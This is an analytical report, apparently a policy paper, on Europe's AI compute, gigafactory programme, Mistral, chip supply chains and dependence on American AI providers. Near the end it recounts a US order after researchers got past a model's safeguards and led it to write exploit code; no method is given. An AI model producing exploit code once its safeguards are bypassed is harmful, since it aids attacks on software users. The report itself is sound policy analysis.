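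AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones come out, so leaving them idle is expensive. A long contract with a large customer reduces the risk of idle chips and makes it easier for the operator to borrow. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a paper for the think tanks interface and Bertelsmann Stiftung, maps large AI data centres in the United States and Europe and finds AI developers behind many of the biggest. Some developers, such as xAI, build their own. Others are anchor customers, committing in advance to use most or all of a site. OpenAI is the anchor customer for Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, planned at 1.2 GW, and Anthropic is the anchor customer for Amazon's 455 MW Project Rainier in Indiana.

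The list covers sites with more than 30,000 chips. It has 22 American entries dated 2025 or earlier, though some are phases of the same site. The EU has two, in Finland and France, both run by the cloud company Nebius.

The large customers of European data centre operators are mostly American. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a European Commission assessment that operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, largely because these contracts pay back the investment faster.

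EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the bidding rules from the EU's joint supercomputing body, put the cost of a site with 75,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) at €4–5 billion or more. Such a site also needs a grid connection of 120 to 150 MW. The largest American sites need about ten times as much power. For example, Sieker lists Colossus 2 at 1 to 1.5 GW.

### Electricity prices, grid connections and permits

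Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited by McNeil (2026) in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. This has a limited effect on the total cost of a data centre because chips are so expensive. A European site running at 150 MW all year would use about 1.3 million megawatt-hours. If an American competitor paid €50 per megawatt-hour, a price chosen only for illustration, paying two or three times as much would add €66 million to €131 million a year. Over five years, the extra cost would be 7% to 16% of the €4–5 billion investment.

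That is a serious disadvantage for a company that rents out the same chips as its American competitors. But it can't explain why the United States has about 15 times as much AI compute as Europe.

Electricity prices and supplies also differ within Europe. The Nordic countries, home to most European AI compute, have plenty of hydropower. Europe 2031 also describes France, with its nuclear plants, and Spain and Portugal, with their solar power, as good places to build.

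It is less clear whether Europe is slower than the United States to connect a site to the grid. Europe 2031 notes that large AI data centres take several years to build even in optimistic scenarios, but leaves open whether European sites would get power sooner or later than sites elsewhere in the West. The wait depends heavily on location. Germany and Poland have former industrial sites with gigawatt-scale grid connections that a data centre could reuse, while a new site of that size may have to wait for power lines and substations.

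The evidence on permits is mostly anecdotal. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports on a planned site at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, which has data cables, a deep-water port and power. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were watching the project but worried about bureaucracy.

### How much Europe is likely to build

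Europe 2031 adds up existing and announced AI data centres in Europe and forecasts about 2 GW of capacity at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. In this forecast, Europe's share of the world's AI compute rises from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls to slightly above 5% in 2031. These figures include Britain and Norway.

To calculate the share, Europe 2031 also forecasts world capacity. It lowers an AI Futures Project estimate of 435 GW by 2030 because it expects shortages in the chip supply chain, especially of EUV machines, to slow growth. World capacity growth has slowed from 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold. Europe 2031 expects it to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, which would take the total from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW.

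As a check, it estimates that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. Half their capacity could produce enough AI chips for 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031, so the forecast is physically possible.

The world total therefore grows more than 12-fold. Europe's five per cent share of 30 GW is 1.5 GW. Europe would need almost 19 GW by 2031 to keep that share, so nearly all of its growth to 21 GW only maintains it.

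Europe's share at the end of 2026 is uncertain, though. If it is nearer 3% than 5%, reaching 21 GW would be a real gain.

The fall after 2028 may also come partly from counting announced projects. Companies rarely announce data centres five years ahead, so the list is less complete for later years. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some plans aren't public yet.

The forecast could also be too high, and by a larger margin, because it assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. If Europe builds only half of the planned growth, it will have about 11.5 GW in 2031, or 3% of the world total. The additional 19 GW would cost around €600 billion at the price per megawatt implied by EuroHPC JU's estimates.

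Some of the largest projects don't have an obvious source of income on that scale. Sieker lists two sites that the French company Sesterce plans in eastern France, each with 600 MW and 500,000 H100 equivalents by 2030. Both are for customers who rent on demand. Sieker also lists a French campus for Mistral that the cloud company Fluidstack plans to expand to 1 GW by 2028, but warns that many of the listed projects have only been announced.

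If the planned projects go ahead, the distribution of compute within Europe will change. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have 37% of European capacity in 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. It lists gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal, and sites of more than 500 MW in countries including the Netherlands, Romania and Italy.

Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would raise Europe's share to 15% by 2031. That would take about 56 GW, and the extra 35 GW would cost roughly €1 trillion on the same assumptions. Chip factories are already producing close to their maximum, so Europe would mostly get chips that would otherwise have gone to other regions. Europe 2031 projects that about nine percentage points of the increase would come from the American share.

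### The AI gigafactory programme

The EU has 19 "AI factories", publicly supported computing centres with up to 25,000 H100e each, which mainly serve researchers and small companies. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100e. In April 2025 the Commission proposed adding five AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 H100e, to train and run frontier models. It planned a €20 billion fund to pay about a third of the construction and equipment costs.

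The Commission's first call for interest in AI gigafactories drew 76 proposals from companies and governments in 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The proposals did not commit anyone to pay for the sites.

EuroHPC JU opened the formal call on 30 July 2026, with more sites and lower minimum sizes. It wants four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases.

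| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute, first phase (H100e) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum compute, second phase (H100e) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Minimum power, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Extra EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

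The rules measure a gigafactory's chips in H100-equivalents, although news reports often describe it as having 100,000 cutting-edge chips. By rated speed, about 40,000 of Nvidia's B300s would be enough to equal 100,000 H100s, but EuroHPC JU uses its own benchmarks for the conversion.

National governments must at least match the EU's money, bringing the public total to about €10 billion. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of the EU's money was committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

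The winning companies have to finance and build each site themselves. Once it is running, the EU and national governments will buy computing time there over five years. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of what the company spends on computing equipment, so the company behind a large site must spend almost €1.2 billion on equipment in the first phase to receive the full €200 million. The promise of public revenue may help a company borrow, but investors still bear most of the risk.

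### Who is bidding

The original deadline for AI gigafactory bids was 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC JU moved it to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC JU had received no bids. That would be weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids just before the deadline.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced another delay on 5 November, moving the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. EuroHPC JU said national governments needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. Eighteen of the EU's 27 members have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe. The Netherlands and Romania, where companies plan some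 of Europe's largest data centres, have not signed it.

One of the bidders is a group made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton. Stan (2026) reported in November, in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, that the companies want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden but haven't yet chosen the Swedish location. The rules allow such a network only if at least one site eventually has 75,000 H100e. A single large site matters mainly for pre-training, which is hard to spread over several sites.

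Portugal is preparing a bid for Sines that includes up to €200 million of national money for computing time. A large site needs that amount from national governments in its first phase.

In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU said it expected to select the winners in early 2027 and that the sites should start work within 18 months. Most sites would then start in the second half of 2028, though medium sites, which have a later deadline, could start towards the end of that year. A winner without a grid connection and permits already in place would probably struggle to meet the schedule. The second phase must be ready within 12 months of the EU releasing the money, so the sites are unlikely to reach full size before 2029.

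### Seven European sites and one American site

Colossus 2 had about 1.2 million H100e in November 2026, judging by Epoch AI's comparison of it with Huawei's site at Horinger. If all seven gigafactories built only the minimum, together they would have about a fifth of that in their first phase and about half in their second.

The sites could expand beyond their initial size. EuroHPC JU expects a medium site to need 15 to 30 MW for its first 25,000 H100e. A medium site must eventually have 120 MW, which would support 100,000 to 200,000 H100e at the same efficiency. By the same calculation, all seven sites together would support 760,000 to 1.7 million H100e if they used all their power, which is comparable to one existing American site.

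Stan reports that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute. This is probably true only of the public network, since 19 AI factories with at most 25,000 H100e each have no more than 475,000 in total. Including private data centres, Europe had perhaps 1.2 to 2 million H100e in mid-2026, so the planned 600,000 would add 30% to 50% to that. Even if the world's compute only doubles each year, it will reach about 160 million H100e by mid-2028, and the gigafactories' first phase, with 220,000, will be just over 0.1% of the world total when it opens.

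The programme therefore can't change Europe's share of compute much. Its minimum of 930 MW is less than 5% of the capacity that Europe 2031 expects in 2031, and private companies are supposed to build most of the rest.

The sites could still be large enough to train a good model. At 40% of its rated speed, a large site in its first phase could repeat the pre-training of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 15 days, and a medium site in about 23. A developer would also need compute for experiments and for serving users, but a European company with Moonshot's skills could do a lot with one of these sites.

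### Are there enough customers?

Sieker argues that only leading AI developers have enough work to fill a gigafactory, and that Europe has too few of them. Of the 36 models known by October 2025 to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations each, 28 came from American developers, six from Chinese developers and two from Mistral. Mistral had already arranged its own large site with Fluidstack. More compute won't help European AI much if it goes unused, though the Commission's plan assumes that a lack of compute is the main constraint.

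Sieker instead suggests combining the demand of many smaller customers, such as carmakers in Germany or health and media companies in Spain. Each would use the site to adapt existing models or run them in its business. The sites would then probably no longer be used to train frontier models, which was the reason for making them so large.

Gigafactories would also have to compete with neoclouds, which often charge less. Several neoclouds, including Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a gigafactory can't rely on customers who want a European supplier. Sieker therefore recommends asking bidders for evidence of demand before choosing them, and having gigafactories compete on services, with ready-made software and help for companies with little AI experience.

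Some of this looks too pessimistic after 2026. Chip rental prices have risen, so the risk of a large European site standing empty has probably fallen. But the extra demand probably came mostly from American developers, and it doesn't mean European companies will use the sites.

The Commission still says Europe needs the sites. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". The 2026 call also deals with several of Sieker's objections. Bidders must show that customers are interested, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts. Public authorities will also be customers, and will take 40% to 50% of their initial computing time as ready-to-use AI services for public offices and small companies. The rest will include managed tools for developers and researchers.

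Public purchases will cover only part of the cost. If national governments match the EU's spending, together they can spend up to 34% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. The site also has to pay for electricity, buildings, staff and loans, so other customers must provide well over half of its income.

The rules allow those customers to be American hyperscalers, especially in the first phase. Bidders that depend on a few large customers must explain how they will attract more European customers over time. Open Future points out that the companies best able to fill the sites are probably those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Services these companies sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from its general rules on European control, but the site must still screen all users.

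Allowing hyperscalers in makes the sites more likely to get built, but European developers would then be less likely to get most of the compute. Lenders value a five-year contract with Microsoft much more than a letter of intent from a German carmaker, so the bids should show how serious the problem is.

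## European AI companies, capital and customers

Mistral, the EU's only developer of large general models, had its best year in 2026. It raised a record sum, borrowed money to build its own data centre and trained a model with a trillion parameters. That model is the best from outside the United States and China, but its score on a broad independent index is less than half that of the leading American models. Mistral is also very small by American standards, for reasons that go well beyond the company.

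### Mistral's money and chips

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest equity round ever by a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round. Mistral's valuation had nearly doubled in a year, judging by *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Mistral works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, but it didn't disclose its revenue when it announced the investment.

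Earlier in the year Mistral borrowed about €830 million from seven banks, its first debt. TechRound reports the loan was for about 13,800 Nvidia chips and a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, which was due to open in the second quarter. That comes to about €60,000 per chip, including the data centre's other costs.

Mistral trains on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so these are probably Blackwell chips, each rated at about 2.5 H100e:

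13,800 × 2.5 ≈ 34,500 H100e.

OpenAI had about 50 times as much, roughly 1.7 million H100e, at the end of 2025. At its recent rate of growth, it would have had twice that by the time Mistral's site was due to open. Mistral also has other chips, so the actual ratio is somewhat smaller.

The new investment won't do much to change this. If Mistral spent the whole €3 billion on compute at the same cost per chip, it could buy 50,000 chips, or 125,000 H100e. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, OpenAI spends the equivalent of Mistral's record round about every 25 days.

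*Europe's AI U-turn raises doubts, hopes* (Struta, 2025) describes Mistral's much larger plan for a 1.4 GW cluster near Paris, supported by the French government, Nvidia and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. A site that size could hold more than a million H100e. It would cost around €45 billion at the price per megawatt that the EU's supercomputing body assumes for gigafactories, so Mistral's partners would have to provide nearly all the money.

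### How Large 4 compares with other models

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights about three weeks later. The model takes text and images as input and uses 49 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

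Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and gives each category a quarter of the total score:

| Model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

Large 4 came tenth of 23 models in one comparison on this index (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). Its category scores are very uneven. Raschka reports 40.6 for office work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

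*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Large 4 preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index in early October. The preview now scores 25 because Artificial Analysis switched to a harder version of the index later that month. On the old version, too, Large 4 trailed open models from the Chinese developers Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

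Large 4 does better when it is compared only with open models on coding. Mistral reports that it scored 19.7% on FrontierCode, a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was close behind at 19.3%, and the comparison leaves out K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't yet public. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to Kimi K3 64% of the time, but to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

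Mistral also promotes Large 4 for cyber defence. The model scored 82% on a test of reproducing and fixing real software flaws, the highest of any model. However, Maier points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models' skills compare, though a security team may still prefer a model that will do the task.

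A shortage of chips for the final training run probably doesn't explain why Large 4 trails the Chinese models. If the 4,000 chips ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed for two months, they performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what Cunningham estimates for pre-training Kimi K3. Mistral's 13,800 new chips have more than three times the computing power of the 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly had, though DeepSeek has Nvidia chips as well. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have better training methods or data, or may have trained their models more on American models' outputs. They may also have had more compute for experiments, but neither company publishes enough to check.

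### Other European developers

Most other European AI companies build specialised models or products. DeepL in Cologne works on translation, Black Forest Labs in Freiburg on image generation and Helsing in Munich on military systems. Lovable in Stockholm sells a tool that builds software from written descriptions. Europe also has strong academic laboratories, many linked through ELLIS, a research network with a joint doctoral programme.

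Struta counted more than 130 generative AI start-ups in Europe in 2025. About a third were in Britain, outside the EU, and another third were in France and Germany combined. Synthesia of London, one of the best known, makes video generators for businesses and was worth $2.1 billion after a funding round that year.

### Is there too little capital?

By June 2025 the European start-ups in Struta's count had raised just over $5 billion in total, compared with $161 billion for American ones. The United States had only about three times as many start-ups, so the average American one had raised about ten times as much. Much of the difference came from a few very large rounds for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The European total is now out of date, since Mistral's latest round alone raised about two thirds of that amount.

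Europe has 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States and about 40% for China, according to a European Commission report cited in a policy paper by Mistral. Europe's share is small partly because many EU countries pay pensions mainly from current contributions, so they have smaller pension funds to invest in start-ups than the United States does.

A tenfold gap in venture capital doesn't fully explain a 32-fold gap in AI funding. Good European companies can also raise money abroad. Samsung led Mistral's latest round, and Mistral's other investors include BlackRock, Nvidia and the Californian firm Andreessen Horowitz. If capital were the only problem, foreign investors would have funded more European companies on this scale.

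But foreign money can draw companies away. The EU has less than 10% of the world's unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion), and about a third of the unicorns it produced have moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The EU now tries to offer companies large investments at home. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, reports that the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the main investors in Mistral's funding round.

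### Few large technology companies

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, and together they owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent data centres to OpenAI and Anthropic and sell those companies' models to their cloud customers. No EU company can do all this for Mistral. ASML led Mistral's previous funding round and uses its models, but has no cloud business through which to sell them.

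European governments and companies tried to create an alternative to the American clouds through Gaia-X. Struta reports that it has produced little of value, and that experts still struggle to understand what it does. Synthesia builds its products on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and sometimes has to use data centres in the United States because it can't get enough capacity in Europe.

A new AI developer doesn't need a rich parent company, however. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Moonshot and Z.ai began as independent start-ups. Europe's lack of large technology companies probably hinders selling models and paying for data centres more than it hinders starting new developers.

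### Twenty-seven national markets

The EU has a single market, but its members keep their own company, tax and employment laws. Mistral complains that rules on employee shares are incompatible between countries and that its chief executive has to travel to complete administrative tasks in person. It says expanding from Berlin to Paris can be more complicated than entering the whole American market.

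These obstacles slow down companies that hire in several countries or sell to many small customers. They matter less to companies that sell access to a model over the internet, and Mistral already operates in 20 countries. Britain has about as many AI start-ups as France and Germany together, even though it has left the single market. London's investors and universities seem to have mattered more than access to that market.

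### Do researchers leave?

European universities train many good AI researchers, but American companies often pay them more and give them more compute. Mistral cites a finding that 40% of EU companies struggle to hire people with AI skills. This doesn't show that emigration caused the shortage, because companies elsewhere also compete for the same people.

The European computer scientists Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Yann LeCun have criticised the EU for funding projects instead of outstanding people. Mistral wants an EU-wide visa for AI specialists that is processed in 15 working days. It argues that tighter American immigration rules give Europe a chance to attract talent.

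Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300, which suggests that a company with enough money can hire in Europe. Many Europeans who work for American companies live in Europe, as Mistral's founders did, so a new European company can recruit them without asking them to move.

### Do European businesses use less AI?

According to Mistral, 12% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU use AI, compared with 25% in the United States. The EU figure is an official statistic, while the US figure comes from a survey by a project that campaigns for small businesses. Differences in the surveys' questions or samples could account for some of the gap.

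Slow AI adoption in Europe can hold back European developers, even though Mistral can sell in the United States and OpenAI can sell in Europe, because companies often prefer suppliers who speak their language, know local law and can install a system on site. Mistral benefits from this preference among large European companies, and would have more customers who share it if smaller companies bought more AI. It also sells to businesses worried about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

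### How much does regulation matter?

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Developers of general models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it could pose a systemic risk. Its developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. By the rough estimate above, Large 4 took about twice that threshold to train.

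Critics object mainly to the combined burden of the EU's rules. Mistral names seven EU laws with overlapping requirements, including the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. A company may have to report the same security incident separately under three of them. Google can bear such costs more easily than a start-up can, so rules written partly with American technology companies in mind may protect those companies. Rules on data may also make training more expensive. Synthesia set up a studio and hired actors because it struggled to license enough video, and it wants simpler rules that would encourage creators to share their work.

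The AI Act is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, two months after Struta reported the 32-fold difference in funding. Investors could have anticipated the law, however. The GDPR had applied since 2018, but Google, Amazon and Meta were already dominant by then.

Experience in Britain and China also suggests that regulation alone doesn't explain the EU's small AI industry. Britain isn't subject to the AI Act, yet its independent start-ups haven't come close to OpenAI either, and it has no counterpart to Mistral. Britain kept most of the GDPR, however, so it is a poor test of the effect of data rules. China requires developers to register public chatbots with the government and censor their answers, and it still has several developers ahead of Mistral.

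The EU has begun to relax its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would, among other things, create a single place to report security incidents and make it easier to use personal data for training. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for most "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, it postponed them until August 2028.

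The delay mainly helps companies that use or sell AI for sensitive areas, so it is more likely to speed up adoption than to help Mistral train better models. The duties for general models still apply. Regulation probably contributes to Europe's weakness but isn't the main cause, and its costs fall most heavily on smaller companies.

### How the causes reinforce one another

A developer with few customers has little revenue, so it can't borrow or raise as much money for chips. With fewer chips, its researchers run fewer experiments, and some leave for companies with more chips. Its next model is then weaker, which gives customers another reason to buy from an American competitor and leads investors to put their money elsewhere.

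Anthropic shows how the same process can help a company with a strong model. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of demand for AI that writes code and carries out long tasks. It then signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of computing capacity, and agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, almost nine times that of the chips Mistral bought with borrowed money.

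Enough investment can make up for low revenue for some years, as it has for the four leading Chinese start-ups. They raised an average of more than $6 billion each in the first eight months of 2026, nearly twice what Mistral raised in its September round. A European developer could grow the same way if investors believed it would eventually find enough customers. More capital or public compute would help Mistral build its next model, but the company would still need customers for that model to pay for the one after it.

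### Can the EU gain without leading in general models?

Many Europeans think the EU should concentrate on using AI well. The EU's economy produces about €18 trillion a year, so raising output by 1% would add about €180 billion a year, almost twice the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. European companies can buy American models or download Chinese ones, and those with valuable data from factories, hospitals or aircraft can adapt a model to their own work.

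Some of these jobs don't need the highest-scoring model. Mistral aims Large 4 at work such as technical drawings, satellite images and chip design. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested the model on finding security flaws in source code and says it found as large a share of them as other leading cyber models, at an attractive cost. Mistral published that result to promote the model, but it shows how a company can choose a model for its performance on one task rather than its overall ranking.

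The EU doesn't yet lead in AI adoption, which is the biggest weakness in the argument that gains from adoption can make up for its lack of large developers. If only about half as many small companies use AI as in the United States, Europe is missing some of those gains. Companies need staff who can change how the work is done and, in some industries, clearer rules. Better access to models won't solve the problem, because companies can already buy them.

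European companies that succeed with specialised products may also pass much of their income to American suppliers, as Synthesia does when it pays Amazon and Google for computing. A company still gains if AI saves it more than it costs. But suppliers could take more of the gains by raising prices, especially for difficult work on which European models are far behind. A capable open model like Large 4 limits how much suppliers can charge for simpler tasks, even if most European companies never use it.

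## What the EU supplies to others and what it depends on

European companies rent American clouds to run American models on American chips, but TSMC can't make those chips without machines from the Netherlands. Each side could hurt the other by refusing to sell, but the United States could do it much faster. In June 2026 an American order took two leading AI models offline worldwide within a day. If Dutch machine deliveries stopped, the supply of AI chips probably wouldn't fall noticeably for more than a year.

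### Europe's strengths in chipmaking

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, which TSMC uses to print the finest patterns on every leading AI chip. ASML in turn relies on two German companies, Carl Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. The companies developed these parts together over decades, so a competitor would have to copy the network of suppliers as well as the machine.

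Imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, lets competing chipmakers test new transistors, materials and machines together years before production starts. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all take part. The EU and its partners are paying for a €2.5 billion pilot line at imec for processes below 2 nm.

Besi, another Dutch company, makes the kind of bonding machines that Huawei needs to stack logic dies, and China's share of Besi's sales rose to nearly half by the end of 2025. Europe is therefore helping to keep EUV machines from China while selling it some of the equipment that could partly make up for not having them.

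### What European factories don't make

Most chips from European factories go into cars, industrial machines and power supplies. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP are strong in these markets, which rarely need the newest processes. The main exception is Intel's plant at Leixlip in Ireland, which uses EUV to make Intel's own processors. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, but it will use processes between 28 and 12 nm, several generations behind those used for AI chips.

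No company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the EU. Europe's last large maker of DRAM, Qimonda of Munich, filed for insolvency in 2009. An AI chip designed in Europe would therefore need logic dies from TSMC or Samsung and memory from South Korea or the United States.

### The Chips Acts

The EU's first Chips Act, adopted in 2023, aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reports that the share is still barely 10.5%, although the act has led to €52 billion of investment. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors said the EU was very unlikely to meet the goal, citing the Commission's own forecast of 11.7% for 2030.

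Investment in new European chip facilities is small by the industry's standards. The European Commission has approved state aid for more than 20 chip facilities of kinds new to Europe, with a total of over €33 billion in public and private investment, according to its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. TSMC spent about $41 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2025 alone.

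The 20% goal also depended on a few very large projects. Intel planned to spend €30 billion on two factories in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, with about €10 billion of German subsidies. They would have been the most advanced chip factories in the EU. Intel postponed them in 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025, when it was losing money and its new chief executive said it had built too much capacity ahead of demand. The subsidies couldn't make up for a lack of customers, which is also the main risk for the EU's AI gigafactories.

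On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, the Chips Act 2.0. The first act focused too much on building large factories and too little on advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from industry, according to the European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The new act would support all of these. It would also speed up permits for chip projects, expand cooperation with partner countries and create a quality label for chipmaking regions, according to w.media's *EU proposes tech sovereignty package* (2026). The Commission's preferred version includes public purchasing of innovative chips and better monitoring of supply chains.

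The proposal went to Parliament's industry committee, and it needs approval from both Parliament and the national governments to become law. Its funding is also unsettled. In November the European chip industry's association, ESIA, was still asking for dedicated money in the EU's 2028–2034 budget (*Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034*, 2026).

The emphasis on design makes sense for AI because a company can design a leading AI chip without owning a factory, as Google has done. A European design could make the EU less dependent on Nvidia, but not on Taiwan. A new leading-edge factory would take several years to build even after a company agreed to run it, so the act is unlikely to give the EU its own supply of advanced AI chips before the 2030s.

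### Dependence on American chips, clouds and models

Nearly all large AI data centres in the EU use American chips. European buyers can order them freely at present, but in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have given 18 close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

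The same rule would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that withdrawing the rule left the underlying legal powers in place.

American companies dominate the European cloud market too. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70% of the market and European providers about 15%. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, can require American providers to hand over data even when they store it abroad.

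These kinds of dependence would cause trouble at different speeds. Chips keep working after delivery, so a ban on new sales would mainly stop European data centres from growing. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account at once, but the customer may be able to move to another provider over some months. A company that uses a closed model over the internet has no copy, so it loses the model as soon as the developer turns off access.

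### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company withdrew the models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed online.

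The order was formally a licence requirement. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, describes a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person. According to Tech Policy Press, officials did not publish the letter, so outsiders know its terms mostly from Anthropic and lawyers.

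The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an older model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from China.

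One report gave another possible motive, a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It had a single source.

Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | The licence requirement took effect | Nobody | Nobody |
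| 26 June | The government exempted some "trusted partners" | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing | The public | The agency as well |

The controls lasted 18 days. To end them, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and staff and compute for joint research. Lutnick confirmed on X that the controls had been lifted, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

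Dragos and Cisco, two American companies that had tested Mythos early, kept their access to a preview version after the US order, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Constantin also wrote that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA probably didn't have working access yet. Earlier that month, ENISA and Anthropic were still discussing the terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

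ENISA waited another three months. It received Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, but got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It still didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1.

### Why the order surprised lawyers and allies

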